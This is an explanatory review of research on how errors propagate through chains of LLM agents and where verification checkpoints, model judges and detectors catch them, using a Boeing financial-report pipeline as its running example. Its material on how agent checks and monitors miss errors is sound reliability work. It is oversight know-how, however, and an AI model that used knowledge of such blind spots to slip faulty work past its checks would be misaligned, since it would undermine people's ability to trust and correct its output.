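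A language model compares each agent's input and output with those in the twin run and scores the difference from 0 to 1. REPA uses many such pairs to estimate how strongly a change in one agent's output changes the next agent's output. To predict the effect on the final output, it multiplies these strengths along each path and adds the results for all paths.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher's notes go to the analyst and to a second agent, which lists business risks. The writer uses the work of both. The disturbance in the notes has size 1. The analyst passes on 0.8 of it, and the writer passes on 0.5 of any change in the analysis. The risk agent passes on 0.6, and the writer passes on 0.3 of any change in the list of risks.

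| Path | Calculation | Effect on the report |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher → analyst → writer | 0.8 × 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Researcher → risk agent → writer | 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Both paths | 0.40 + 0.18 | 0.58 |

An equal disturbance starting with the analyst has an effect of only 0.5. The researcher's error has a larger effect, despite travelling further, because it takes two routes. The table also shows that improving the analyst would help most. Halving the share it passes on lowers the total from 0.58 to 0.38, whereas halving the risk agent's share lowers it only to 0.49.

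The actual method tracks four kinds of change: factual errors, invented content, departures from the source and irrelevance. Each strength is therefore a small grid of numbers, so the model can represent a factual error in one agent's output leading to irrelevant text in the next. None of the numbers can be negative, so an additional path can only add to the disturbance. If the writer notices that the analysis and the list of risks contradict each other and discounts both, the model can represent this only as a lower average strength.

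REPA was good at ranking conditions by how far a planted error would change the final output. Its rank correlation with the measured changes averaged 0.84 across three Qwen models (1 would mean identical order). Direct regression, which predicted the final change from the planted one without using information from the agents in between, averaged 0.47. REPA was barely better than direct regression at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 compared with 0.25 to 0.26. In a wider test on ten sets of questions, REPA's rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

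The scoring in the main test was not fully blind, because the model that compared the texts also received information about the planted error, though it was told to ignore it. In a later check with a different scoring method, the model's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for factual errors (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less well for invented content (0.60).

Yu and colleagues also used REPA to choose one agent in each workflow to receive retrieved documents. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than with no retrieval, and the workflows used 16% more tokens. Most of that gain may come from having the documents, whichever agent receives them. Compared with giving them to only the chosen agent, giving them to every agent used many more tokens and was 2 points more accurate with one model, 4 points less accurate with another, and clearly more accurate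 with the third. Yu and colleagues did not test giving the documents to one agent chosen at random, which would have shown how much REPA's choice mattered.

In a more direct test of the choice of agent, the researchers disabled agents in six workflows, which cut accuracy from about 32% to 17%, then restored one agent's original instructions. Accuracy recovered to about 31% when they used REPA to choose the agent, more than when they chose at random, always chose the last agent, or chose the one whose work had changed most. But a disabled agent produced only a placeholder, which is much easier to locate than a plausible wrong figure.

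The evidence for REPA comes only from Qwen models in workflows with a fixed structure. The researchers suggest about 100 measurements per agent, and a team would presumably need to repeat them after replacing a model. REPA also predicts how much the content will change, not how likely the pipeline is to fail. One wrong digit can ruin a financial report even though rewording the whole report might do no harm. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) proposes a method for estimating the likelihood of failure. It combines a range of failure rates for each agent with a model of how the agents' failures interact to produce a range for the whole system's failure rate.

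### What the 17-fold figure measures

The layout of a pipeline should also affect how errors spread. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the often-quoted figures that agents amplify errors 17.2 times when they work independently, but only 4.4 times under central coordination. The study compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each layout a similar computing budget. It used 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

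In the *independent* layout, three agents worked in parallel without communicating, and the system joined their outputs without comparing them. *Centralised* teams had a coordinator that assigned the work and checked the results. *Decentralised* teams debated the answer, and *hybrid* teams combined a coordinator with some direct discussion.

The two ratios estimate, from the tokens in the run logs, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They do not count wrong answers. Kim and colleagues define a separate ratio for those, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The third column below gives that ratio, calculated from the average success rates in the paper.

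| Layout | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent | Widely quoted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

These success rates match the results on four of the six benchmarks. When the other two are included, the failure ratio becomes about 1.14 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralised ones.

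The single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) nevertheless treats 17.2 and 4.4 as ratios of failure probabilities. The same paper includes a proof that such a ratio cannot exceed the number of agents, which was three for the independent teams.

The quoted ratio also did not predict success. Decentralised teams completed the most tasks despite having the second-highest ratio, and the ratio's effect was not statistically significant in a regression that included other features of the teams. Kim and colleagues also report that teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. On average, the reduction in errors did not lead to more completed tasks.

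These averages combine types of task with very different results. Centralised teams completed 63.1% of the financial analysis tasks, compared with 34.9% for a single agent, because several agents could investigate different parts of a question at once. In a planning game where each move depended on the previous one, the single agent completed 56.8% of the tasks and centralised teams completed 28.2%.

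None of the four teams was a fixed chain like the one that wrote about Boeing, so the study cannot show how far an error travels down such a chain. It does suggest that combining several agents' work without comparing it is a bad idea. This may depend on the model, though, because when the researchers later tested two Gemini 3 models on web research, independent teams did slightly better than a single agent.

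### When a chain removes errors

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that errors can fade as answers pass through a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, then wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and compared them with reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how poorly the reference facts support the text, not the share of false claims. But factual accuracy, which they measured separately, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

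What happened to the claims helps to explain how both could fall. The table combines the results for the two handoffs.

| Fate of a claim at a handoff | Share |
|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 35.2% |
| False claim kept | 21.3% |
| False claim weakened | 19.4% |
| Claim deleted | 11.4% |
| False claim made worse | 7.3% |
| True claim distorted or removed | 3.8% |
| Claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

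Deleting a doubtful statement improves the hallucination score even when the statement was true. A survival rate has the same weakness, so the procedure above counts omissions separately from corrections.

The corrected share is close to the correction rate of 0.3 per step used earlier to illustrate how repair limits the growth of errors. That rate is probably too optimistic for most pipelines, because these agents were rewriting short answers on familiar subjects and could compare them with what they had learned in training. An analyst who receives a wrong figure for one company's costs has much less to check it against.

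The main runs also cannot separate the effect of a longer chain from that of changing models. GPT-5.3's average score equals the first position's average to six decimal places, and LLaMA-3-70B's equals the third's. Evidently GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third, so LLaMA might have scored better in any position.

A smaller comparison of all six model orders suggests that both position and model matter. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338, about 0.09 lower than when GPT-5.3 went first in the main runs. Chains that ended with LLaMA scored lower, at 0.263 and 0.271. With GPT-5.3 last, accuracy was about 0.79, the same as at the start of the main runs, so the loss of accuracy may be due to LLaMA rather than the length of the chain.

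Access to documents helped factual accuracy more than additional agents did. In two comparisons by Jamshidi and colleagues, retrieval scored 0.815 and 0.798 for accuracy, while the three-agent chain scored 0.769. A single agent without documents also scored higher than the chain, at 0.792.

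## Where to place the checks

Documents improve a pipeline's output only if some step checks the work against them, and each check takes time and money. A builder can place a *checkpoint* at a handoff to check one agent's output before the next agent uses it, or run a single *end check* on the finished report. Singh and Pawar, who traced the wrong figure for Boeing's costs, compared these designs and concluded that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify." Their results favour checkpoints in that pipeline but do not show that timing is the reason.

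### How detection falls along the pipeline

The experiments used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a dataset of questions and known answers about company filings. After the researcher agent wrote its notes, software planted 346 wrong numbers in them, two or three per question. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The analyst, writer and reviewer then worked from the altered notes without access to the filings.

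The Boeing error shows why checking gets harder at later steps in the pipeline. Anyone with the filing can look up the $71.2 billion figure, but checking the 8.3% rise requires finding both years' costs and redoing the calculation. No single figure can confirm or refute the writer's remark about supply-chain disruption.

Singh and Pawar tried two ways of finding the planted errors after each stage. GPT-4o, acting as a judge with no source to consult, looked for suspicious claims. A number matcher, ordinary software with no language model, compared the figures with the correct values.

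| Output checked | Found by model judge | Found by number matcher | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's notes | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's draft | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Nearly all of the decline came before the reviewer, which edits the text but transforms it little. The paper argues that the earlier transformations destroy the information needed to check a claim, but the number matcher still found two-thirds of the errors in the final version. In the paper's example, the writer's sentence about supply chains keeps the figure of $71.2 billion, so a checker with access to the filing could have caught the error.

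Some of the decline probably occurs because agents dropped errors from the text, leaving nothing to find. The percentages count all 346 errors, including any that an agent had already left out, and the writer had only 300 to 500 words. In a later experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no checks, 92.2% of the planted errors were still present after the analyst's step, 65.9% after the writer's and 60.7% at the end. The 23.7% that neither method found in the final version are therefore not all still in it, although the paper describes them as surviving undetected.

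A better judge model finds more errors, but plausible ones are harder to catch. In the researcher's notes, where errors were easiest to see, four other models found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5-397B) of them. They found 71% to 98% of the wrong percentages, because a large shift often produces an absurd value, but only 49% to 86% of the wrong dollar amounts. A cost of $71.2 billion is plausible for Boeing, so a model without the filing has little reason to question it. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for these judges, and a judge that flags many correct figures would also score well on detection.

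### Three designs compared

The placement experiment used the same 346 errors and compared three setups: no check, a number matcher after the reviewer, and number matchers at all three handoffs. When a matcher found a wrong figure, it passed the next agent a note with the correction.

| | No check | End check | Checkpoint at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of planted errors | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
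| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The end check could not improve the report because it ran after the last agent, when no agent remained to act on what it found. The pipeline was otherwise identical to the one with no check, so the 2.3-point difference in error survival (eight of 346 errors) can only be variation between runs. The experiment therefore compares checks that can change the output with one that cannot.

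An end check can also send work back. *Meta-Agent* (2026) describes a system that finds where an error began when a check fails. If an upstream agent made the mistake, the system reruns that agent and then the later one. Singh and Pawar did not test an end check that could send a report back, but the number matcher's 67.1% in the final version suggests that such a check could have removed many errors. It would still require more work than an early check, because the analyst and writer would have to redo their steps.

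The checks also had access to information that a real pipeline often lacks. In the detection experiment, the number matcher could use FinanceBench's answers, the supporting passages and the researcher's notes from before the software altered them. A real pipeline may have the filings, but it has no list of correct figures.

The choice of errors also favoured early checking. Every planted error entered right after the researcher, just before the first checkpoint. A check there cannot catch mistakes made later, such as a faulty division by the analyst or a cause invented by the writer. The experiment included no planted errors of this kind, so it cannot show how much a later check would help against them.

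### What the corrections cost

The quality score fell from 4.44 with the end check to 3.93 with checkpoints. Singh and Pawar attribute this mainly to corrections that the next agent did not use. The checkpoints intervened 266 times, and in 87 of those cases (33%) the wrong number disappeared but the right one did not replace it, which left a gap in the analysis. Only one intervention rejected a correct figure, so false alarms do not explain the drop.

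The size of the loss is uncertain. Compared with no check, the checkpoints lowered quality by only 0.23 points. The designs with no check and with an end check differed by more than that, scoring 4.16 and 4.44, even though they produced their reports in the same way. The score also measured whether a report was consistent with itself, without comparing it to the filings, so an accurate report with a missing number would lose points but a fluent report based on the wrong cost figure would not.

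The researchers suggest, but did not test, putting the right value directly into the next agent's input. Their number matchers added about 0.9 seconds to a run, but a check that needs a language model would take longer and cost more.

Agents that check their own work can also find errors without fixing them. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The agents tried to verify their finished results 99.5% of the time, and when a check reported an error, it was right in about 93% of cases. But many wrong results passed the checks, and many of the errors the agents detected remained unfixed.

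### When the same errors pass every check

Adding checkpoints looks like an easy way to compensate for a weak one. The paper's formula encourages this view. The checkpoint after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the planted errors, the one after the analyst 51.7% and the one after the writer 10.7%. The shares that escaped are therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, and multiplying them gives the predicted share that escapes all three:

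0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The formula predicts that 10.6% of errors, or about 37, will pass all three checkpoints, but 80 (23.1%) did. The paper instead compares its prediction with the survival rate of 16.2%, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is. The survival rate is lower because at least 24 of the 80 uncaught errors disappeared anyway, presumably when an agent left them out.

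Multiplying the checkpoints' miss rates works only if each checkpoint catches its usual share of the errors that earlier ones missed. The checkpoint after the researcher missed 85 errors. At their overall catch rates, the checkpoint after the analyst should have caught about 44 of these and the one after the writer about four more, but together they caught five. Nearly all the errors these two flagged were ones that an earlier checkpoint had already flagged.

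This overlap is unsurprising because all three checkpoints used the same method. A matcher that doesn't treat "71200" and "$71.2B" as the same amount will fail at every handoff where that mismatch occurs. Singh and Pawar mention reformatting, rounding and unit conversion as reasons for missed errors.

The 89.3% escape rate also overstates how poorly the last checkpoint performed, because most of the errors counted as escaping were already gone from the writer's draft. With checkpoints in place, only 24.6% of the planted errors, about 85, were still present in that draft, and the checkpoint there flagged 37. If all 37 were among those 85, it caught about 44% of the errors it could have found, which is still lower than the 74% caught after the analyst and the 78% after the researcher.

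*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyses what happens when successive checks miss some of the same errors. Suppose a check catches 70 of every 100 errors and can never recognise the other 30. Running it ten times still leaves those 30. Real checks are usually less extreme, but each round removes the easy errors first, so a growing proportion of the remaining errors are hard to catch.

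In Han's main example, half the answers are wrong at the start. Each check accepts every right answer and, on average, 30% of the wrong ones. The right-hand column assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer, where 0 means the misses are independent and 1 means they are identical.

| Checks passed | Accepted answers that are wrong, independent misses | Accepted answers that are wrong, overlapping misses |
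|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

After five checks, the true error rate is about 20 times the rate that multiplication predicts. More checks can do harm if they reject correct answers. In another of Han's examples, the share of accepted answers that are correct peaks at 79% after five checks and drops to 62% after twenty, because the checks eventually remove correct answers faster than the remaining wrong ones.

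These figures come from chosen values, but real models' mistakes also overlap heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the models had made mistakes independently, fewer than one such item would be expected.

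A standard formula converts the overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges: *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), where *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.13, or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges this similar could not raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member 71.8%. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but the result was similar when the judges had to choose the better of two answers.

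Adding a different kind of check can catch many more errors than repeating the same one. On the researcher's notes, the model judge missed 28.0% of the planted errors and the number matcher missed 8.1%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 2.3% of the errors, which is the rate Singh and Pawar found. Adding the judge at that point caught 20 errors that the matcher had missed, whereas two further rounds of number matching caught five. The comparison spans two experiments and leaves out the judge's false alarms, but it suggests adding a second method before repeating the first.

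To measure how much a check's misses overlap, a tester can run it twice on the same real errors from the pipeline and count how many it misses both times. If the check misses 30% of errors on each run, it would miss about 9% both times if the misses were independent. If it misses close to 30% both times, repeating the check would be almost useless.

Overlap also affects which verdicts to check when several agents vote on an answer. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine agents that are each wrong 20% of the time, except that in one case out of ten they all share bad evidence. About a quarter of the verdicts can be given a further check. If bad evidence misleads each agent 80% of the time, it is best to check the verdicts with close votes. If it misleads them 90% of the time, checking close votes leaves 10.0%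 of verdicts wrong, while starting with unanimous votes leaves 6.7% wrong. At that rate, about a quarter of unanimous verdicts are wrong before checking.

### Placement in other pipelines

Late checks can work well where the output can still be tested. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent on 500 software problems. At chosen steps, the model generated up to five possible actions and selected the best one.

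| Steps checked | Share of all steps | Problems solved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
| Writing the fix | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| Closing steps | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The differences between placements are too small to rank them, because each result with checks comes from a single run and runs without checks varied by about as much. Early checks showed no sign of doing better, and checking every step more than doubled the cost for no clear benefit. In the last steps, a checker can still run and test a program, but it can't recover the calculation behind a sentence about supply chains from the sentence alone.

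*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that checking less often can save computation and sometimes improve accuracy in step-by-step reasoning. The best frequency depended on the model and the computing budget.

A well-placed check is useless if it accepts every result. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of check, both run after every subtask. One was a general-purpose model that judged the result against the subtask's instructions. In the paper's own system, VERIMAP, the model that planned the work also wrote specific tests for each subtask. Both systems could retry a failed subtask and make a new plan.

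On BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming tasks, the pipeline solved 28.4% both without checks and with the general-purpose checker. That checker passed wrong results in 71.6% of the tasks, which is every task the pipeline failed. VERIMAP solved 40.5%, though it also rejected correct results in 21.6% of the tasks. The test set had only 74 tasks, and the two systems used different plans as well as different checks. General-purpose checking did raise accuracy on school mathematics problems from 57.2% to 87.0%, and on questions about news articles it beat VERIMAP with two of the three planning models.

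One of the paper's examples shows that a check can come a step late and still work if it has the original material. The task was to find a value of *x* for which no value of *a* satisfies a given equation. An agent rearranged the equation to isolate *a*, found that the denominator was zero at *x* = 2 and *x* = −2, and gave both as answers. But at *x* = −2 the numerator is also zero, and the original equation holds for every *a*. The general-purpose checker received only the rearranged equation and approved the answer. VERIMAP's plan supplied the original equation at the next step, and a test there caught the mistake.

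### A rule for placing checks

One rule consistent with these results is to check a claim before a step transforms it, while it can still be compared with its source, and again before any action that cannot be undone. Here is how that rule could apply to the four agents that wrote about Boeing.

| Point in the pipeline | Comparison | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | Extracted figures with the filings | Misread or outdated figures |
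| After the analyst | Growth rates with a fresh calculation from the checked figures | Faulty arithmetic |
| After the writer | Numbers and stated causes with the analysis and filings | Claims the writer added |
| Before publication | The final text with the filings | Anything still wrong |

A builder who can add only one checkpoint should probably put it after the researcher, unless tests show that most errors begin elsewhere. Further checks are most useful where agents add new claims or where a different method is available. Singh and Pawar also recommend checking before a pipeline merges parallel agents' work or saves a claim to shared memory, where any later agent may read it, but their experiments covered neither case.

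Software pipelines can combine early and late checks. *Spec Kit Agents* (2026) describes a system that checks the specification, the plan and the task list before any agent writes code. This can catch a reference to a nonexistent function while it is still one line in a plan. The system also tests the finished program as a final check.

The rule about irreversible actions holds however well an end check detects errors. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a check after execution is useful for audits but cannot prevent harm that has already happened. If an agent emails a customer the wrong figure, the email has already been sent by the time an end check finds the mistake.

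Irreversible actions appear to be rare enough to check individually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models and classed only 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. Claude classified the actions without seeing their full context, and almost half of the sample was software work, so the share could be much higher in a pipeline that sends messages or moves money.

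The amount of checking can vary with what an agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) applies this idea to claims an agent stored earlier. In one test, allowing a second round of checking raised the share of safe cases in which the agent proceeded from 17% to 100%, with no harmful actions. It also raised the average cost of checking about twentyfold.

Factory engineers have faced the same placement problem. *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) gives a method for deciding where on a production line to put inspections that sometimes miss defects. It shows that the best policy does not always follow a simple pattern. Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five popular rules of thumb. For several of them, how well the rule performed was unrelated to the condition that was supposed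 to make it work. Builders of agent pipelines should likewise test proposed placements by planting errors at several steps, giving every check the same ability to correct them, and comparing how many errors survive.

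## What a check needs in order to work

A checkpoint can catch a wrong claim only by comparing it with something that contradicts it. The reviewer in the Boeing example had nothing but the draft itself to check the draft against, so moving that reviewer to an earlier handoff would not have helped.

Checks therefore differ mainly in what they compare a claim with. The last column of this table lists errors that each check cannot catch, however well it works.

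| Check | Compares the claim with | Can catch | Must miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review for internal consistency | The rest of the document | Contradictions, such as costs that rise on one page and fall on the next | An error the whole document repeats |
| Second model without sources | What it learned in training | Absurd values and familiar facts stated wrongly | A plausible error about a fact it never learned |
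| Second model with sources | The documents it receives | Misread figures and unsupported claims | Errors in the documents themselves |
| Fixed rule or lookup | A formula, format or trusted list | Violations of the rule | Anything the rule does not cover |
| Human expert | The record, experience and new evidence | A wrong source, or a badly chosen question | Whatever the expert has no time or means to investigate |
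| Formal proof checker | The rules of logic | Any invalid step | A valid proof of the wrong statement |

### How the checks perform

*Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) compared several checks on a five-stage pipeline in which GPT-4o searched for documents and answered questions. Mishra planted errors in 1,500 runs, for example by replacing the top search result with a false document or by deleting words such as "possibly" from an intermediate result. Mishra used other runs, which had no planted errors and produced correct answers, to measure how often each check raised a false alarm.

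| Check | Planted errors found | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reviews its own final answer | 12.8% | 14.5% |
| Software compares several versions of the final answer | 24.3% | 6.2% |
| Software checks the retrieved documents | 41.7% | 4.1% |
| CHARM, Mishra's system, checks each stage | 89.4% | 5.3% |

The self-review flagged correct runs slightly more often than faulty ones, so its flags carried no useful information. The final answer usually followed from the earlier stages, and the model had nothing else to compare it with.

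CHARM has four components. The first scores whether the retrieved documents support each stage's output, the second measures how far the meaning has drifted from earlier stages, and the third detects unexpected rises in the model's confidence. The fourth stops the pipeline when a weighted sum of these scores passes a threshold. On questions from HotpotQA, the document check alone found 61.2% of the errors and the drift check alone found 54.7%. Together they found 79.4%, close to the 82% expected if their misses were independent.

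A false document at the start of a pipeline is hard to detect because everything downstream is consistent with it. CHARM therefore also compares later stages with a summary of the top three search results, but this helps only if those results don't contain the same error. When Mishra added three plausible but false documents to each run in one test set, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%.

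The planted errors were probably easier to find than natural ones. The 89.4% counts only errors that CHARM flagged within one stage of their entry, but it flagged every planted error before the final stage. Mishra also tried CHARM on 50 runs that had gone wrong without planted errors, and it flagged 38. The other 12 went wrong only in the final stage, which CHARM does not cover, so a pipeline with stage-by-stage checks still needs a check on the finished text.

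Fixed rules give consistent results, but only on what they cover. A schema validator, a common example, is software that rejects a record whose fields do not fit a required format. Fronset's *Schema Filling and Fact Extraction Need Different Models and Checks* points out that a validator cannot detect a wrong or missing fact, because a wrong or incomplete list of facts can still fit the format. The wrong cost for Boeing, $71.2 billion, would pass because it is a valid dollar amount. In Fronset's own benchmark, the median model scored 9.24 out of 10 for producing structured output but only 6.93 for extracting facts.

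A human expert can look beyond the record by calling the company or ordering another medical test. But experts are scarce, and they don't see everything. In production engineering, the work of keeping live computer systems running, judging an agent's work means assessing hours of actions whose results appear only later, and the people best able to do so are the on-call engineers, whose time is expensive and who understand only part of the system (Beckett, 2026). Experts can also follow a wrong suggestion, as doctors did in the experiments with suggested diagnoses.

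### How often a flag has to be right

When a check flags a message, the simplest response is to remove it before the next agent reads it. This tends to help if the message was wrong and hurt if it was right. Let *G* be the average gain in accuracy from removing a wrong message, and *L* the average loss from removing a right one, both in percentage points. If a share *p* of the flagged messages are wrong, removing one changes accuracy on average by

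*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

This is positive only if

*p* > *L* ÷ (*G* + *L*)

The share *p* is the check's *precision*, and the right-hand side is the break-even point.

The numbers for this calculation come from Gong and colleagues, who tested downstream models with and without upstream messages. GPT-4o mini received drafts of 150 database queries, 92 of them wrong. Removing the wrong drafts raised its accuracy on those tasks by 10.9 points. Removing all 150 lowered its overall accuracy by 1.3 points, so its accuracy on the 58 tasks with correct drafts must have fallen by about 20.7 points. The break-even precision is therefore 20.7 ÷ (10.9 + 20.7), or about 66%.

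On the questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, removing a wrong message gained only 1.7 points, while removing a right one lost 25.4, so a check does more harm than good on these questions unless at least about 94% of the messages it flags are wrong.

The experiments also included a real detector, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received each message with the evidence and judged whether the conclusion was likely to be wrong. The table compares its precision with the break-even point. For MuSiQue, the break-even point is calculated from the published averages in the same way.

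| Task | Break-even precision | Detector's precision | Wrong messages found | Accuracy before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 66% | 91.8% | 60.9% | 40.0% → 46.0% |
| MuSiQue | 74% | 81.1% | 42.9% | 53.9% → 55.3% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 94% | 35.0% | 43.8% | 74.2% → 73.0% |

Accuracy rose where the detector exceeded the break-even point and fell where it did not, although the changes are small for samples of 120 to 160 tasks. Even when given the evidence, the detector missed between 39% and 57% of the wrong messages.

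The detector's low precision on 2WikiMultihopQA is partly due to there being few errors to find. Only 13% of the messages were wrong, so random flags would have been right 13% of the time. The detector was right nearly three times as often and still lowered accuracy. On the database task, where 61% of the drafts were wrong, random flags would have lowered accuracy only slightly. Filtering a good upstream agent's messages is therefore harder than filtering a poor one's.

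CHARM would have the same difficulty in a pipeline that rarely fails. If one run in ten contained an error, CHARM would produce about 89 correct flags and 48 false alarms per 1,000 runs at Mishra's rates. Only 65% of its flags would be right, even though it flags 5.3% of error-free runs.

A builder can lower the break-even precision by choosing a better response to a flag. Gong and colleagues also tried removing the flagged message and giving the task to a different model. Based on their averages, the break-even precision for this response is about 37% on the database queries and 33% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The same detector then raised accuracy on all three tasks, to 49.3% on the database queries and 76.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA. Some of the gain probably came from using a stronger model, which a builder could have used from the start.

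### Accuracy and yield

A check can detect a wrong record without being able to correct it. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six kinds of safeguard for language-model pipelines, in which voting and self-correction only withheld doubtful records and did not repair wrong ones.

Withholding records can raise *accuracy*, the share of released records that are right, while lowering *yield*, the share of all records that the pipeline releases. Suppose a pipeline extracts 1,000 records and 800 are right. A check withholds 150 of the wrong records and 50 of the right ones. Accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, but yield falls from 100% to 80%, and users get 750 right records instead of 800.

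Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens to the 200 withheld records. If a person completes them, that person spends their time on the records most likely to be wrong. If nobody does, the result may be acceptable for a market survey, but in a list of a patient's drug allergies, a missing entry can be as dangerous as a wrong one.

Gong and colleagues also found that flagged answers were hard to repair. On the database task, having a model judge and repair them raised overall accuracy only from 40.0% to 40.7%. Asking the downstream model to refine its own work raised it to 42.0%, and removing the upstream message raised it to 46.0%.

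Yield can also be low before any check runs, because models sometimes return no usable answer. Fronset's *Answer Coverage and Conditional Quality* (2026) reports that Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 9.67 out of 10 for extracting structured facts but answered only 40% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.54 and answered 80% of the time. At those rates, Qwen would leave 600 of 1,000 documents for a retry or a fallback, and DeepSeek would leave 200.

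InfoQ advises replacing generation with fixed lookups where possible, and improving the initial extraction before adding checks. In the Boeing pipeline, software could copy the cost from a known row of the filing, so no model has to write the number. If the researcher never extracts a figure, a later check can at best report that it is missing.

### Asking the upstream agent

A pipeline can also ask about a doubtful message before deciding what to do with it. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) built AgentAsk, a small language model that reads each message between agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and how to word it. They trained it first on examples from a stronger model. Further training rewarded questions that needed no follow-up, penalised repeated questions and took into account whether the final answer was right.

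The researchers sorted faults at handoffs into four types. The table's middle column comes from their audit of 824 logs, and the last column comes from later tests of AgentAsk.

| Type of fault | Share of faults in the audit | Settled by one question |
|---|---|---|
| Missing detail, such as a unit or condition | 29.1% | 82.5% |
| Wrong or malformed result | 36.8% | 75.4% |
| Unclear reference, such as one name for two things | 27.3% | 58.3% |
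| Task given to an agent that lacks the skill | 6.8% | 49.5% |

"Settled" means only that AgentAsk judged another question unnecessary, so the last column does not show how often the reply was correct. The effect on final answers is better evidence. Across four multi-agent frameworks, AgentAsk raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 3.29 to 3.45 points, which removed about one failure in six. Using GPT-5 in the same role raised accuracy by 4.40 to 4.69 points. The paper's headline figure of 4.69 comes from GPT-5, not the trained module.

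The small model was much cheaper to run. On school mathematics problems in one framework, it made the pipeline 8% slower and 4.9% more expensive, while GPT-5 made it 29% slower and 34% more expensive. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, and stronger agents may leave fewer gaps for questions to fill.

Asking the upstream agent a question works best when that agent has the missing information. If the researcher left out the year of a figure, it can add the year. But if the analyst asks the researcher to confirm $71.2 billion, the researcher may repeat the number from its notes without opening the filing. Asking for the page and row of the table is likely to work better, because the researcher has to go back to the filing to answer properly.

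### Checkers from the same family

Gong and colleagues provide some evidence that models from the same developer don't always overlook the same errors, although a builder might expect them to because their training may be similar. They took the 92 database tasks on which GPT-4o mini had received a wrong draft and gave them, without the drafts, to eight other models. Two of these, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, came from OpenAI, which also developed GPT-4o mini.

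| Replacement model | Developer | Accuracy alone, all 150 tasks | Gain on the 92 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | 44.0% | 17.4 points |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 48.7% | 21.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 40.7% | 9.8 points |
| GLM-4.5 Air | Zhipu | 42.0% | 17.4 points |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 46.7% | 14.1 points |
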